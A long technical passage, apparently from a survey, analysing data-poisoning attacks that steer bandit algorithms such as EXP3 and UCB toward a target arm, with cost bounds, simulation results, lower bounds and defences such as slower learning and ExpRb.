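### Better learners are cheaper to hijack

The limit on the attack's cost grows with the learner's regret bound, so a lower regret rate reduces the attack's cost, as Ma and Zhou point out. With M = 1, ρ = 0.5 and a million rounds, a learner with a regret rate of 0.5 plays other arms at most 2,000 times, and the attack costs at most 2,000. With a regret rate of 0.9, both limits rise to about 502,000, so the attacker can't be sure that the learner will play the target even half the time.

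A learner that ignores its losses and chooses an arm uniformly at random in every round cannot be hijacked. With two arms, it plays the wrong one in about half of the rounds, however long the attacker keeps reporting losses of 1. But it also never improves when losses are reported honestly. The attack works because EXP3 responds to evidence that one arm is better, and without that response there would be no reason to use the algorithm.

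The theorem compares upper bounds, so it does not prove that the learner with the better guarantee will take less tampering to hijack in every game. A learner with a poor worst-case bound may still respond quickly to the particular losses in the template. For instance, UCB has no useful guarantee against arbitrary losses, yet earlier researchers hijacked it with very little tampering.

### How EXP3's weights change under attack

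The regret bound limits the total number of non-target plays but does not show when they happen. Take the simulated game from the previous section, where the true loss is always 0.5 for the target and 0 for its rival. Let T be a million and η the tuned value of 0.00083.

The weights are easy to track through the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the target's weight to the rival's. When the log-odds are 0, the learner is equally likely to draw either arm. When they are 2, it is about seven times as likely to draw the target as the rival.

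In the first round each arm has probability 0.5. If the learner draws the rival, it observes a loss of 1, so the estimated loss is 1/0.5 = 2 and the target's log-odds rise by 2η. If it draws the target, the estimated loss is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the log-odds fall by η. The average change is half of 2η minus half of η, or η/2.

The average change stays at η/2 for the rest of the game, but the individual steps become very uneven. Once the rival's probability has fallen to 0.01, a hundred rounds contain on average 99 draws of the target and one of the rival. Because the target does have a loss, each draw of it lowers its log-odds by 0.5η/0.99, for a total of about 50η. The single draw of the rival raises them by 100η, because EXP3 divides the falsely reported loss by the rival's small probability.

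After t rounds, the log-odds are ηt/2 on average. Replacing the random log-odds with this average gives an approximate probability of 1/(1 + exp(ηt/2)) for the rival. Added up over a long game, these probabilities come to about

(2 ln 2)/η ≈ 1,665 non-target plays.

The attacker must change a 0 to a 1 on each of those plays, so the attack cost is also about 1,665. Under the approximation, most of this cost occurs near the start.

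| Rounds completed | Chance of drawing the rival next | Non-target plays so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 450 |
| 2,500 | 26% | 940 |
| 5,000 | 11% | 1,380 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 1,630 |

By this estimate, about 98% of the attack's total cost comes in the first 1% of the game, but the attacker has to keep attacking until the end. If it stopped, the rival's weight would stay the same whenever the learner drew the rival and received its true loss of 0, while the target's weight would keep falling with every loss of 0.5. EXP3 would gradually return to the rival.

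The estimate of 1,665 plays happens to equal the regret bound because the reported gap in this game is 0.5. It is half of the 3,330 plays that the theorem allows. The estimate is approximate because it ignores the randomness of the log-odds, which is reasonable in the early rounds, when each step is small. Once the rival's probability is close to η, or about one in 1,200, a single draw of the rival moves the log-odds by about 1, and the weights jump instead of changing smoothly. This probably adds a few dozen plays over the rest of the game.

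The same approximation can explain why the attacker reports a loss of 1 for the rival when a smaller increase would also make the target look better. A smaller increase means less corruption each time, but it leaves a smaller gap between the arms, so the learner takes longer to abandon the rival.

| Reported loss of the rival | Approximate non-target plays | Approximate attack cost |
|---|---|---|
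| 1.00 | 1,665 | 1,665 |
| 0.75 | 3,300 | 2,500 |
| 0.60 | 8,300 | 5,000 |
| 0.50 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

In the last row the two arms look equally good, and the learner continues to play the rival half the time.

Lowering the target's reported loss as well would widen the gap, but it has the same drawback as the coupons in the previous section. A reduction of 0.01 throughout the game would add up to a total change of close to 10,000, about six times the total for the whole attack on tuned EXP3.

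### What the simulations found

Ma and Zhou ran this game for four values of T, with ten trials each. The first three columns of the table come from their results. The regret figures follow from the attack cost, which equals the number of non-target plays.

| Rounds T | Target's share of plays | Attack cost | Regret on reported losses | Regret on true losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81.5% | 185 | 93 | 408 |
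| 10,000 | 91.3% | 872 | 436 | 4,564 |
| 100,000 | 96.3% | 3,670 | 1,835 | 48,165 |
| 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 14,500 | 7,250 | 492,750 |

Without the attack, EXP3 played the target in only 1.5% of a million rounds. The attack almost exactly reversed the learner's behaviour because the two arms differ by 0.5 in both the true and the reported losses, but the reported losses make the target the better arm instead of the rival. The false ranking was therefore about as hard for EXP3 to learn as the true one would have been.

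Between a thousand and a million rounds, the reported regret per round fell from 0.093 to 0.007, while the true regret per round rose from 0.41 to 0.49.

The attack worked fairly well even in the shortest game, which lasted a thousand rounds, though the attacker had to alter nearly one round in five. The attack cost per round fell from 0.185 in the shortest game to 0.0145 in the longest, which confirms the theorem's main prediction that this cost falls as the game gets longer.

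The total cost grew faster than the square root of T, the rate one would expect from the tuned version of EXP3. A thousandfold increase in T multiplied the cost by 78, which corresponds to growth of roughly T^0.63, whereas square-root growth would have multiplied it by about 32. Growth slowed as T increased, with successive tenfold increases multiplying the cost by 4.7, 4.2 and 4.0, compared with 3.2 each time for square-root growth.

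The most likely explanation is a low learning rate. Ma and Zhou do not give the rate for these runs, but the reported regret of 7,250 in the longest game rules out the tuned value. If the rate was constant, the approximation (2 ln 2)/η gives about 0.0001 for the longest game, a ninth of the tuned value. At that rate, EXP3's general bound allows up to about 14,700 non-target plays, so the observed 14,500 is consistent with the theorem.

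The simulations therefore support the theorem's claim about vanishing costs, but they give little indication of the attack's cost against a well-tuned learner. The estimate of 1,665 suggests that this cost would be almost nine times lower. The simulations also use only two arms with constant losses, while the theorem covers many arms and irregular losses.

### Earlier attacks on learners built for fixed distributions

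Most research on manipulating bandits assumes that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, as *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes in its review of the field. Attacks in that setting already made every other arm look worse than the target. Steering EXP3 uses the same basic idea but differs in what the attacker has to know.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) begins with an attacker who knows every arm's average reward. Whenever the learner plays a non-target arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to bring that arm's average slightly below the target's. A learner whose regret grows as log T then plays non-target arms only about log T times, so the total reduction in reward also grows as log T. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack because a real attacker would rarely know the averages.

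Another attack subtracts the same fixed amount from every reward of a non-target arm. This works only if the amount exceeds the largest gap between any other arm's average reward and the target's. With a smaller amount, at least one arm still looks better than the target, and the learner settles on that arm instead. An attacker who doesn't know the gap can choose a very large amount to be safe, but will then change the rewards more than necessary.

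Jun and colleagues solve this by having the attacker estimate the averages during the attack. The attacker records the genuine rewards it intercepts and keeps a running average for the target, with a safety margin that shrinks as data arrive. When the learner plays another arm, the attacker lowers the reward until that arm's reported average is below the target's average minus the margin. Jun and colleagues worked out versions for UCB and ε-greedy.

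In their simulations, ε-greedy played the target arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in only 6 without the attack. UCB played the target in all but 2 of ten million rounds under attack and in only 156 without it. Against UCB, the attacker did most of its tampering near the beginning, when it pulled the rival arm's average down so far that UCB did not try that arm again for a very long time.

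That attacker has to know which algorithm it faces. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Shroff (2019) remove this requirement. Their attacker estimates how far each arm's average reward is above the target's, adds a margin for the uncertainty in both estimates, and subtracts the result from the reward each time the learner plays that arm. They prove that this hijacks any learner with logarithmic regret, and that the total amount subtracted again grows only with the logarithm of T. In their simulations, the general attack subtracted slightly more in total than Jun and colleagues' attack on ε-greedy, and much more than their attack on UCB.

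Estimates of this kind are unreliable when losses can follow any pattern. Suppose the target's loss is always 0.5, and the rival's is 0.9 for the first half of the game and 0 after that. By halfway, an attacker who relied on averages would conclude that the rival was clearly worse and that its losses needed little or no alteration. The attacker would then pass on losses well below the target's, possibly until its average for the rival reflected the change. An attacker who always reports 1 for the rival avoids this problem, because the target's loss is below 1 in every round.

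This is possible because the maximum loss is known, which would help against UCB too. If the target's losses come from a fixed distribution with an average below 1, the template pairs that distribution with a constant loss of 1 for the other arms. UCB's guarantee covers this problem, so UCB would also settle on the target, and the attacker would have nothing to estimate. Jun and colleagues could not use this method because they allow rewards with no lower limit, such as rewards with normally distributed noise, so no single report is certain to be bad enough. They also allow changes of any size and leave bounded rewards to later work.

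The ceiling also has a drawback for the attacker. Jun and colleagues' attacker can drive a rival's average down with one enormous change, but Ma and Zhou's must wait for the learner to play the rival many times. Always reporting a loss of 1 for the rival can also change the losses more than necessary. If the rival's true loss is 0.8 and the target's is 0.5, EXP3 will learn to prefer the target without an attack, but the attacker still adds 0.2 every time the learner plays the rival. An attacker with reliable estimates could make smaller changes and accept a slower move to the target.

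All of these attacks require changing one arm's reported rewards without affecting the learner's estimate of the target's reward. In linear models the rewards are linked, so an arm whose features are the average of two others' can never have a higher estimated reward than both. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give a test for which targets an attacker can reach while the average change to the rewards per round shrinks toward zero.

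## Steering EXP3 to an arm that is always the worst

The simple template fails if the target arm has the maximum loss of 1 in every round, because the learner then receives a loss of 1 whichever arm it plays and does not learn to prefer the target. With two arms, EXP3 plays each one half the time on average. If the other arm's true loss is 0, the attacker changes the reported losses by a total of about 500,000 over a million rounds and still does not control the learner.

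The same problem arises when the target's loss is only close to the maximum. Zeng and colleagues tested this on UCB with the film *Glitter* as the target, for which only about 1.6% of ratings were positive. One of the attacks they compared replaced every reward from the nine other films with the lowest possible reward. After a million rounds, UCB was still choosing the other films nearly half the time.

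Since the attacker cannot make the other arms look any worse, it has to make the target look better.

### A margin that shrinks over time

Ma and Zhou solve the problem with a more general template. It still reports a loss of 1 for every non-target arm. In round t, it reports a loss for the target of at most

1 − t^(α + ε − 1),

where α is the learner's regret rate and ε (epsilon) is a number between 0 and 1 − α that the attacker chooses. If the target's true loss is already below this ceiling, the attacker leaves it alone. The distance between the ceiling and 1 is the margin. For EXP3 with ε = 0.25, the margin is 1 divided by the fourth root of t.

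| Round | Margin | Highest loss reported for the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 0.968 |

The margin has to shrink because the attacker now alters the loss whenever the learner plays the target, which is nearly every round if the attack works. With a constant margin of 0.1, the alterations would total about 100,000 over a million rounds, or about T/10 over T rounds.

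But if the margin shrinks too fast, the learner can meet its regret bound while rarely playing the target arm. With ε = 0, EXP3's margin would be 1/√t, which adds up to about 2,000 over a million rounds. Over the same rounds, tuned EXP3 with two arms has a regret bound of about 1,665. It could therefore play the rival in every round after the first 28,000 and still stay within that bound.

Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021) had already used a margin of this form in *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*. They study a designer who changes the payoffs of a game to make several no-regret players choose particular actions. The designer may be a government that wants people to cooperate or an attacker who wants to exploit them. They point out that the sum of the margins must grow faster than the players' regret. With the formula above, the sum grows as T^(α + ε), so ε sets how much faster it grows than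 the regret.

The attacker therefore needs more information than in the easy case. It has to count the rounds and know the learner's regret rate, or at least an upper limit on it. If it assumes a rate of 0.5 and sets ε to 0.25, but the learner's true rate is 0.9, the margins add up too slowly to guarantee that the learner ends up on the target.

### Balancing the two costs

The environment has fixed the target's true losses in advance, so the template is again a complete table of losses, and the learner's regret bound applies to it. As before, let M × T^α be that bound and N the expected number of non-target plays.

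Each time the learner plays a non-target arm, it falls behind the target by at least the margin in that round. The margin is smallest in the last round, where it is T^(α + ε − 1). The reported regret is therefore at least N × T^(α + ε − 1), which gives

N ≤ M × T^α / T^(α + ε − 1) = M × T^(1 − ε).

The attacker pays at most 1 for each of these plays. When the learner plays the target, the attacker pays at most the margin. Even if it paid the margin in every round, the sum would be at most T^(α + ε)/(α + ε). The expected attack cost is therefore at most

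M × T^(1 − ε) + T^(α + ε)/(α + ε).

A larger ε reduces the first term, because a wider margin drives the learner to the target sooner, but increases the second. The limits below are for tuned EXP3 with two arms and a million rounds.

| ε | Limit on non-target plays | Limit on the cost of lowering the target's loss | Limit on total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 418,000 | 6,600 | 425,000 |
| 0.2 | 105,000 | 22,600 | 128,000 |
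| 0.25 | 52,700 | 42,200 | 94,800 |
| 0.3 | 26,400 | 78,900 | 105,000 |
| 0.4 | 6,600 | 279,000 | 286,000 |

As T grows, the term with the larger exponent dominates, so the total limit grows most slowly when the exponents are equal, at ε = (1 − α)/2. Both terms then grow as T^((1 + α)/2). For EXP3, ε is 0.25 and the limit is of order T^(3/4), compared with √T in the easy case. Ma and Zhou's theorem covers any no-regret learner, since (1 + α)/2 is below 1 whenever α is.

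The balanced ε does not always minimize the total change to the losses in a game of limited length. If the constant in front of the first term is larger than the one in front of the second, a larger ε is better for the attacker. If it is ten times as large, the best ε is about 0.33 for a million rounds and 0.29 for a trillion. This probably explains why the best ε was between 0.3 and 0.4 in simulations by Ma and colleagues, although their formula gave 0.25. They suspected that their games were too short and ran longer ones, up to 100 million rounds, in which the best ε moved closer to 0.25.

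### A fixed margin

An attacker who knows T can use the same small margin m in every round. The limit on non-target plays is then M × T^α/m, and the attacker lowers the target's loss by at most mT in total. For tuned EXP3 over a million rounds, the sum of these two limits is smallest at a margin of about 0.041, where each is about 40,800. Their sum of 81,600 is slightly lower than the 94,800 for the shrinking margin, but both totals grow as T^(3/4). The main advantage of the shrinking margin is that the attacker doesn't need to know T.

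Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, found the same trade-off for a mediator who pays players to settle on a particular outcome of a game, one that no player could improve on by changing only their own action. The mediator compensates players when others depart from the plan and adds a small bonus for following it. A larger bonus persuades players sooner but costs more once they comply. If players' regret grows as √T, the best fixed bonus makes the average payment and the share of rounds off the plan both shrink as T^(−1/4), so the total payment and the number of rounds off the plan both grow as T^(3/4).

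The equal split between the two costs depends on how fast the learner responds to the margin. Under EXP3's bound, doubling a fixed margin halves the limit on non-target plays and doubles the cost of lowering the target's loss. In the attack on UCB by Zeng and colleagues, two-thirds of the records are for the target because raising the target's average by 1% more requires about 1% more fake high rewards for the target but about 2% fewer fake low rewards for the other arms. In their attack on ε-greedy, the saving is only 1%, so the attacker divides the records equally between the target and the other arms.

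### When the target reaches the maximum only sometimes

Many targets fall between the easy case and the hardest one. For example, a product might sell steadily but go out of stock for a few days, during which its loss is 1 for every visitor. Ma and Zhou cover such games by counting the number of rounds, τ (tau), in which the target's loss is within some fixed distance ρ of the maximum.

In all other rounds, the easy-case limit of M × T^α/ρ non-target plays applies. In the τ difficult rounds, the number of non-target plays cannot exceed τ, and the margin argument also limits it to M × T^(1 − ε). After the first few rounds, the attacker needs to lower the target's loss only in the difficult rounds. With the balanced ε, both the number of non-target plays and the total cost are therefore of order

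T^α + min(τ, T^((1 + α)/2)).

If τ is 0, this is the limit for the easy case. If the target is always near the maximum, τ equals T and the second term dominates. A small number of bad rounds adds little. Suppose the target's loss is 0.5 except in 1,000 of a million rounds, when it is 1. For tuned EXP3 with two arms, the limit on non-target plays is about 3,330 in the ordinary rounds and 1,000 in the bad ones. Lowering the target's loss adds at most about 240, for a total of less than 4,600. The attacker doesn't have to know τ or predict the bad rounds, because under the template it intervenes only when the target's loss is above the ceiling.

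### The hardest case with a million rounds

This example has two arms, a million rounds and the tuned learning rate of 0.00083. The target's true loss is always 1 and the other arm's is always 0, so the attacker has to reverse the largest possible gap. The attacker uses the shrinking margin with ε = 0.25.

The log-odds calculation from the easy case gives a rough idea of the cost. In each round, the log-odds of drawing the target rise on average by the learning rate times the margin. After t rounds they have reached about

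0.00083 × (4/3) × t^(3/4).

After 10,000 rounds, the learner still has about a 25% chance of playing the rival next, compared with 1.5% in the easy game. By then it has played the rival about 3,500 times. Over the whole game, it plays non-target arms an estimated 7,700 times.

Each of those plays adds 1 to the attack cost. The margins over a million rounds add up to about 42,000, minus about 800 because the margin doesn't count toward the cost when the learner plays the rival. The total is near 49,000, or about 5% of T. Most of the cost now comes from rounds in which the learner already plays the arm the attacker wants.

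This figure is approximate and probably low, because it ignores the randomness of the log-odds. That randomness matters more here than in the easy case because the margin is so small. Near the end of the game, with the rival's probability at 0.01, the margin raises the log-odds by only about 0.003 over a hundred rounds, while a single draw of the rival moves them by 0.08. These random movements repeatedly raise the rival's probability and may add several thousand plays to the estimate. The theorem's limit of 94,800 allows for them.

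### The simulation

Ma and Zhou simulated this game with EXP3. Without an attack, the learner played the target in 0.81% of a million rounds. With the attack at ε = 0.25, it played the target in 92.4% of rounds, and its total true loss rose from about 8,100 to about 924,000. Always playing the rival would have given it a total loss of zero.

The attack cost was 114,000. The learner played the rival in about 76,000 rounds, each adding 1 to that total, so the other 38,000 came from lowering the target's loss. The table compares results for four game lengths with those for the easy game, in which the target's true loss was 0.5.

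| Rounds T | Attack cost, target's loss 1 | Cost per round | Attack cost, target's loss 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 420 | 0.42 | 185 |
| 10,000 | 2,840 | 0.28 | 872 |
| 100,000 | 18,500 | 0.19 | 3,670 |
| 1,000,000 | 114,000 | 0.11 | 14,500 |

Over these lengths, the cost grew roughly as T^0.81, somewhat faster than the theorem's T^0.75. Growth slowed as the games got longer, with successive tenfold increases in T multiplying the cost by 6.8, 6.5 and 6.2. Growth at T^0.75 would multiply it by 5.6 each time.

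The simulated figure is more than twice the estimate of 49,000, but the two describe differently tuned learners. Without an attack, the simulated learner had a regret of about 8,070 over a million rounds, well above the limit of 1,665 for tuned EXP3. A learner this slow to abandon a bad arm when the reported losses are true will also be slower to abandon the rival arm when they are false.

With ε = 0.4, the learner played the target in 98.1% of a million rounds, but the margins add up to about 279,000. The remaining non-target plays bring the attack cost to about 290,000, roughly two and a half times the cost at ε = 0.25. An attacker who cares mainly about the target's share of plays might accept that, but the attack would no longer alter only a small share of the total loss.

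### Whether the cost is modest

For games of realistic length, the changes to the losses are larger than "modest" suggests. In the simulation with a million rounds, the average change was 0.11 per round, out of a possible 1. Even against a tuned learner, the average is roughly estimated at 0.05, compared with less than 0.002 for the easy attack.

When the attacker's total change to the losses grows as T^(3/4), its average change per round falls only as T^(−1/4), so the game has to become 10,000 times as long for the average to fall by a factor of ten. By the estimate for tuned EXP3, the attacker would need about 500 million rounds to bring its average change down to 0.01. A large advertising network might reach that number, but a small shop with a few thousand visitors a day would not.

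In the simulated game, each unit of false loss still added about eight units to the learner's true loss. The attacker also made the learner choose the worst possible arm more than nine times out of ten, even though it had to overcome the largest possible difference between two arms.

However, the attacker needs much more access to the reports. In the simulation of the easy game, it changed about 1.5% of them. In the hardest game, it has to change every report, because it lowers the target's loss and raises the rival's. Many of the new values would also look strange. In the shop, every true loss is 0, 0.5 or 1, so a reported loss of 0.97 does not match anything a visitor could have done.

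Ma and colleagues avoid this by having the designer report either the lowest or the highest possible loss, with probabilities that give the right average, instead of an in-between value. In the shop, the attacker would report a margin of 0.03 by reporting 3% of the visits without a reaction as purchases. In the simulated EXP3 game, this would reduce the number of altered reports from a million to about 114,000 without changing the average cost.

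One test of the method used rock-paper-scissors, with two players running Exp3.P. The designer wanted one player to choose rock and the other paper, so the first would always lose. With ε = 0.3, the players chose this combination in 88% of ten million rounds, whether the designer used in-between losses or only the extreme ones. The designer changed the players' losses by a combined average of 0.40 per round with in-between losses and 0.41 with only extreme ones. The largest possible change is 4 per round, 2 for each player, so even over ten million rounds the average was still about a tenth of the maximum. In games of 10,000 rounds, the players chose the combination only about a third of the time.

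Few products are so unpopular that an attacker would need the shrinking margin. When visitors' reactions are independent draws, the shrinking margin has a lower guaranteed attack cost over a million rounds than the simple template only if fewer than about 1.8% of visitors would buy the product.

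## The least an attacker must spend

The amounts of false loss in the last two sections are limits, estimates or measurements for particular attacks, so a better attack might need less. But Ma and Zhou show that when the rival arm's true loss is 0, any attacker who hijacks EXP3 must add at least a certain amount of false loss, which depends mainly on the learning rate.

### Why EXP3 cannot be moved for free

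EXP3 lowers an arm's weight only after a loss on that arm, so an attacker who wants to make a rival arm less likely to be chosen has to report losses for that rival.

Suppose every visitor shown the rival product buys it, so its loss is always 0, and the seller of the target can only hand out coupons. Even if the coupons bring the target's loss down to 0 in every round, neither weight changes, so the site keeps choosing each product with probability one half.

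Ma and Zhou turn this observation into an inequality. Let p be the probability that the learner draws an arm in some round, and L the loss the attacker will report if it does. The arm's estimated loss e is L/p if the learner draws it and 0 otherwise.

1. The update multiplies the arm's weight by exp(−ηe). No weight ever rises, so the sum of the weights cannot rise either, and the arm's new probability is at least p × exp(−ηe).
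2. Since exp(−x) is never below 1 − x, the new probability is at least p − ηpe.
3. The learner draws the arm with probability p, so pe averages p × p × (L/p) = pL. The arm's probability therefore falls by at most ηpL on average.

The quantity pL is also the average loss the learner receives from this arm in that round. Write S for the expected total of these losses over the whole game. The arm's expected probability can never drop more than ηS below its starting value, and adding up over T rounds gives

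expected plays of the arm ≥ T × (starting probability − ηS).

The derivation puts no restriction on how the attacker chooses its reports. They may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the attacker may know the algorithm, the learning rate and the current weights. The inequality would hold even if the attacker could report losses above 1.

### The floor in the two-arm game

In a game where the rival's true loss is always 0 and the target's is always 0.5, the rival starts with probability 0.5. For the learner to play the rival in only a vanishing share of rounds, ηS has to reach about 0.5, so S must be about 0.5/η. Because the rival's true loss is 0, the attacker must add all of S. With a million rounds and the tuned η of 0.00083, the attacker must add at least about 600. Leaving the rival 1% of the rounds would still require at least 589.

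The simplest attack, which reports a loss of 1 for the rival, requires an estimated total change in losses of 1,665. Part of the gap between this and the lower bound arises because the first step of the derivation ignores that lowering one weight also lowers the sum of the weights. At a probability of one half, the probability really falls by only half as much as the inequality allows. Correcting for this with the log-odds approximation from the easy case raises the lower bound from 0.5/η to (ln 2)/η, or about 830. The rest of the gap comes from the target's own losses of 0.5, which keep pushing probability back towards the rival and double the change required.

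An attacker who knows that the learner is tuned EXP3 can succeed with slightly less corruption. While the rival's probability is above one third, reporting 0 for the target as well as 1 for the rival widens the gap with less corruption than changing the rival's loss alone. This phase lasts about 830 rounds, and the total corruption drops to about 1,560. Under the same approximation, no attack on this game needs less, so the proved lower bound is too low by a factor of less than three.

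Ma and Zhou's simulated attacker spent 14,500 on this game. That figure suggests a learning rate of about 0.0001. If so, an attacker needed to spend at least about 5,000 against the simulated learner.

With more arms, the attacker has to remove the starting probability of every rival. If nine rivals all have a true loss of 0, they start with a combined probability of 0.9, and the floor is 0.9/η. For ten arms, a million rounds and η tuned for those values, that is about 1,330. The attacker has to add less loss to suppress rivals whose true losses are above 0, because those losses also count towards S.

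### What the theorem covers

Ma and Zhou's theorem applies to attackers who do not know which algorithm they face. If an attack can make every algorithm with regret rate α play the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds, then the attack's expected cost is at least of order T^α for some bandit problem and some algorithm with that regret rate.

The proof uses the same two-arm game and a version of EXP3 with η = β/T^α, where β is a constant. EXP3's regret bound becomes

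(ln K/β) × T^α + (βK/2) × T^(1−α).

Since α is at least one half, the first term sets the growth rate, so this version of EXP3 has regret rate α. The lower bound on attack cost, 0.5/η, equals T^α/(2β). Any attack that works on all these algorithms therefore has a worst-case cost of at least order T^α, and the simple template matches that order in the easy case.

The theorem guarantees a high attack cost for at least one algorithm, not necessarily for all of them. When α is 0.9, that algorithm is a version of EXP3 that learns very slowly. Tuned EXP3 also easily meets a regret bound of order T^0.9, but the simple template hijacks it with an attack cost of order √T.

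Hijacking an algorithm with a regret rate near one half does not always require an attack cost of √T, either. Auer and Chiang's algorithm has nearly optimal regret on arbitrary losses, but its regret grows only as log T when each arm's losses come from a fixed distribution. This condition holds in the two-arm game, where the template sets the reported losses at a constant 0.5 for the target and 1 for the rival. The algorithm would therefore abandon the rival after about log T plays, and the attack cost would be no more than about log T.

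Knowing the algorithm doesn't let an attacker get below the lower bound for EXP3, but it helps a great deal against some learners built for fixed distributions. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) determines, up to small factors, the smallest total change to the rewards that will hijack three of these learners. The total is about √(log T) for UCB and Thompson sampling, and about log T for ε-greedy.

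Zuo's attack makes the rival arm look worse by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of times the learner has played it. The learner therefore plays that arm only about (log log T)/2 times over T rounds. In simulations with a million rounds, UCB and Thompson sampling never played it more than twice. When the gap between the arms and the standard deviation of the noise were both 1, the attack on UCB changed the rewards by a total of 15.9, while Jun and colleagues' earlier attack changed them by 241.7.

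An attacker must change UCB's feedback by a minimum amount because UCB gives a bonus to arms with few plays. After N plays of a rival arm, the bonus is of order √(log T/N), and the attacker has to lower the arm's average by at least that much to stop UCB from playing it. The total change over N plays is therefore at least of order √(N log T), which is smallest when N is 1. The attacker cannot keep N that low with ε-greedy, which tries every arm at random about log T times regardless of its past results.

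These attacks use reported losses of unlimited size, which aren't possible when losses must lie between 0 and 1. But EXP3's floor doesn't depend on that range. A single loss could nearly eliminate the rival, but the learning rate is so small that the loss would have to be in the thousands.

### The gap when the target is always worst

When the target's true loss is always 1, known attacks change the losses by far more in total than the lower bound requires. For EXP3, the lower bound still grows as √T, while the shrinking-margin attack makes a total change of up to order T^(3/4), the same order that Ma and colleagues had reached for players running Exp3.P. For tuned EXP3 and a million rounds, the lower bound is 600 and the attack's total change is an estimated 49,000. If the player's regret rate is T^α, the exponents are α for the lower bound and (1 + α)/2 for the attack, so they get closer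 as α approaches 1. Ma and Zhou leave the gap as an open problem.

The lower bound is low here because it includes only the losses added to the rival, while in this game the attacker must also lower the target's loss.

A tailored attack appears to require much less total change to the losses. The attacker could report 0 for the target and 1 for the rival until the rival's probability is about one in 800, and then report 1 for both arms. After that, it would have to change the loss only when the learner played the rival. If the log-odds followed their average exactly, the changes over the whole attack would total about 9,300.

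Equal reported losses do not keep the rival's probability near zero, because the loss estimates are noisy. The log-odds move randomly without favouring either direction, and a probability that starts near zero has much more room to rise than to fall. By a rough calculation, the rival's expected probability would climb back to about 0.25 by the end of the million rounds, and the learner would play the rival well over 100,000 times, at a cost of 1 each time. The attacker therefore has to keep some margin between the reported losses throughout the game, which makes T^(3/4) a plausible but unproved minimum cost for tuned EXP3.

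In a later study of mediators who pay players, Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for every game length T. They construct players whose regret is at most 2√T and who ignore the mediator except in the few rounds when it offers a substantial payment. Once the budget is gone, these players continue to play as before. The total must therefore grow with T, but the proof does not establish how fast.

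*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves a lower bound with exponent 3/4 for a related problem. One player, the optimiser, wants a no-regret opponent to choose the first of two actions. The opponent earns a point whenever the two players' choices match, so the optimiser has to choose the first action slightly more than half the time, even though it earns nothing when it does. In the proof, the opponent keeps choosing the second action until it has accumulated all the regret it is allowed, which takes longer the smaller the optimiser's margin over one half.

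If the allowance is √T, an optimiser that uses one fixed mixture of actions falls short of its ideal total by at least order T^(3/4). In an example with a million rounds, the best fixed mixture uses the first action about 51.3% of the time and loses about 76,000 points. An attacker faces the same trade-off when the target is always worst. But the bound does not carry over to attacks on EXP3, because an attacker can vary its margin from round to round and EXP3 does not deliberately use up its allowance.

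Zeng and colleagues answered the corresponding question for UCB with planted records, proving how large an attack must be to succeed.

### Slow learning as a defence

The floor is 0.5/η, so a learner can raise it by lowering η. The table shows this effect in the two-arm game with true losses of 0 and 0.5 over a million rounds.

| Learning rate | Floor on attack cost | Estimated cost of the simple attack | Regret bound | Estimated regret without an attack |
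|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00083 (tuned) | 600 | 1,665 | 1,665 | 830 |
| 0.00025, or T^(−0.6) | 1,990 | 5,520 | 3,010 | 2,760 |
| 0.000032, or T^(−0.75) | 15,800 | 43,800 | 22,000 | 21,900 |

Lowering the learning rate η from its tuned value to T^(−0.75) multiplies both the floor on the attack and the learner's expected regret in this game by 26. The regret bound rises by a factor of only 13 because half of the tuned bound is an allowance for noisy estimates, and that half almost disappears when η is small.

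Even against the slowest learner in the table, the attack still gets the target played in about 96% of rounds. A learner with a rate of T^(−0.9) would play the target in only about 72% of rounds, but it would also play the worse arm in 28% of rounds if nobody tampered with its losses.

Slow learning makes more sense as protection against an attacker with a limited budget. A budget of 10,000 is more than enough against tuned EXP3, whose true regret under attack would be close to 500,000. Against EXP3 with a rate of T^(−0.75), the simple attack would exhaust that budget after about 22,000 rounds. The learner would then drift back to the better arm, and its true regret would be about 34,000. By these estimates, the slower rate is worth using if the chance of such an attack is above roughly 4%. An attacker with a budget of 50,000 would defeat both learners, so choosing between the rates requires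 some idea of the attacker's budget.

Other ways of making a learner harder to hijack involve the same tradeoff. Zuo quotes an earlier result that, for fixed distributions, some attacker with a budget of order R can make an algorithm's regret grow in proportion to T, where R is the algorithm's regret without an attack. An algorithm that takes a large budget to hijack must therefore have high regret on some problems even without an attack.

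Under Zuo's defence, regret grows in proportion to T. The learner usually plays the arm with the best average so far, but gives every other arm a small fixed probability in each round. If that probability is 5% and there are two arms whose average rewards differ by 0.5, the learner loses about 25,000 in reward per million rounds without any attack. To keep the better arm looking worse over those rounds, an attacker has to remove at least 0.5 from its reward in each of about 50,000 exploratory plays, which also comes to 25,000. Both amounts grow in proportion to T, so an attack eventually fails if its total tampering is a vanishing share of T. Zuo proves that with a small enough exploration probability, the learner can keep any chosen fraction below 1 of the best arm's total reward, apart from a vanishing share of T.

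## Bandit algorithms built to withstand corrupted losses

Slowing EXP3 down reduces the influence of true and false reports equally. ExpRb, an algorithm by Yang and colleagues, instead corrects EXP3's estimates at the step where tampering does the most damage.

EXP3 divides each reported loss by the probability of playing that arm, which magnifies false reports about rarely played arms. If EXP3 draws an arm with probability 0.05, an attacker who waits for the draw can shift the arm's estimated loss by 20 for every unit they change the reported loss.

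### How ExpRb compensates

ExpRb starts from the original version of EXP3, which uses rewards and explores a little at random. It adds a bonus between 0 and 1 to an observed reward, to make up for reward that an attacker may have removed, and then divides the sum by the probability of choosing that arm.

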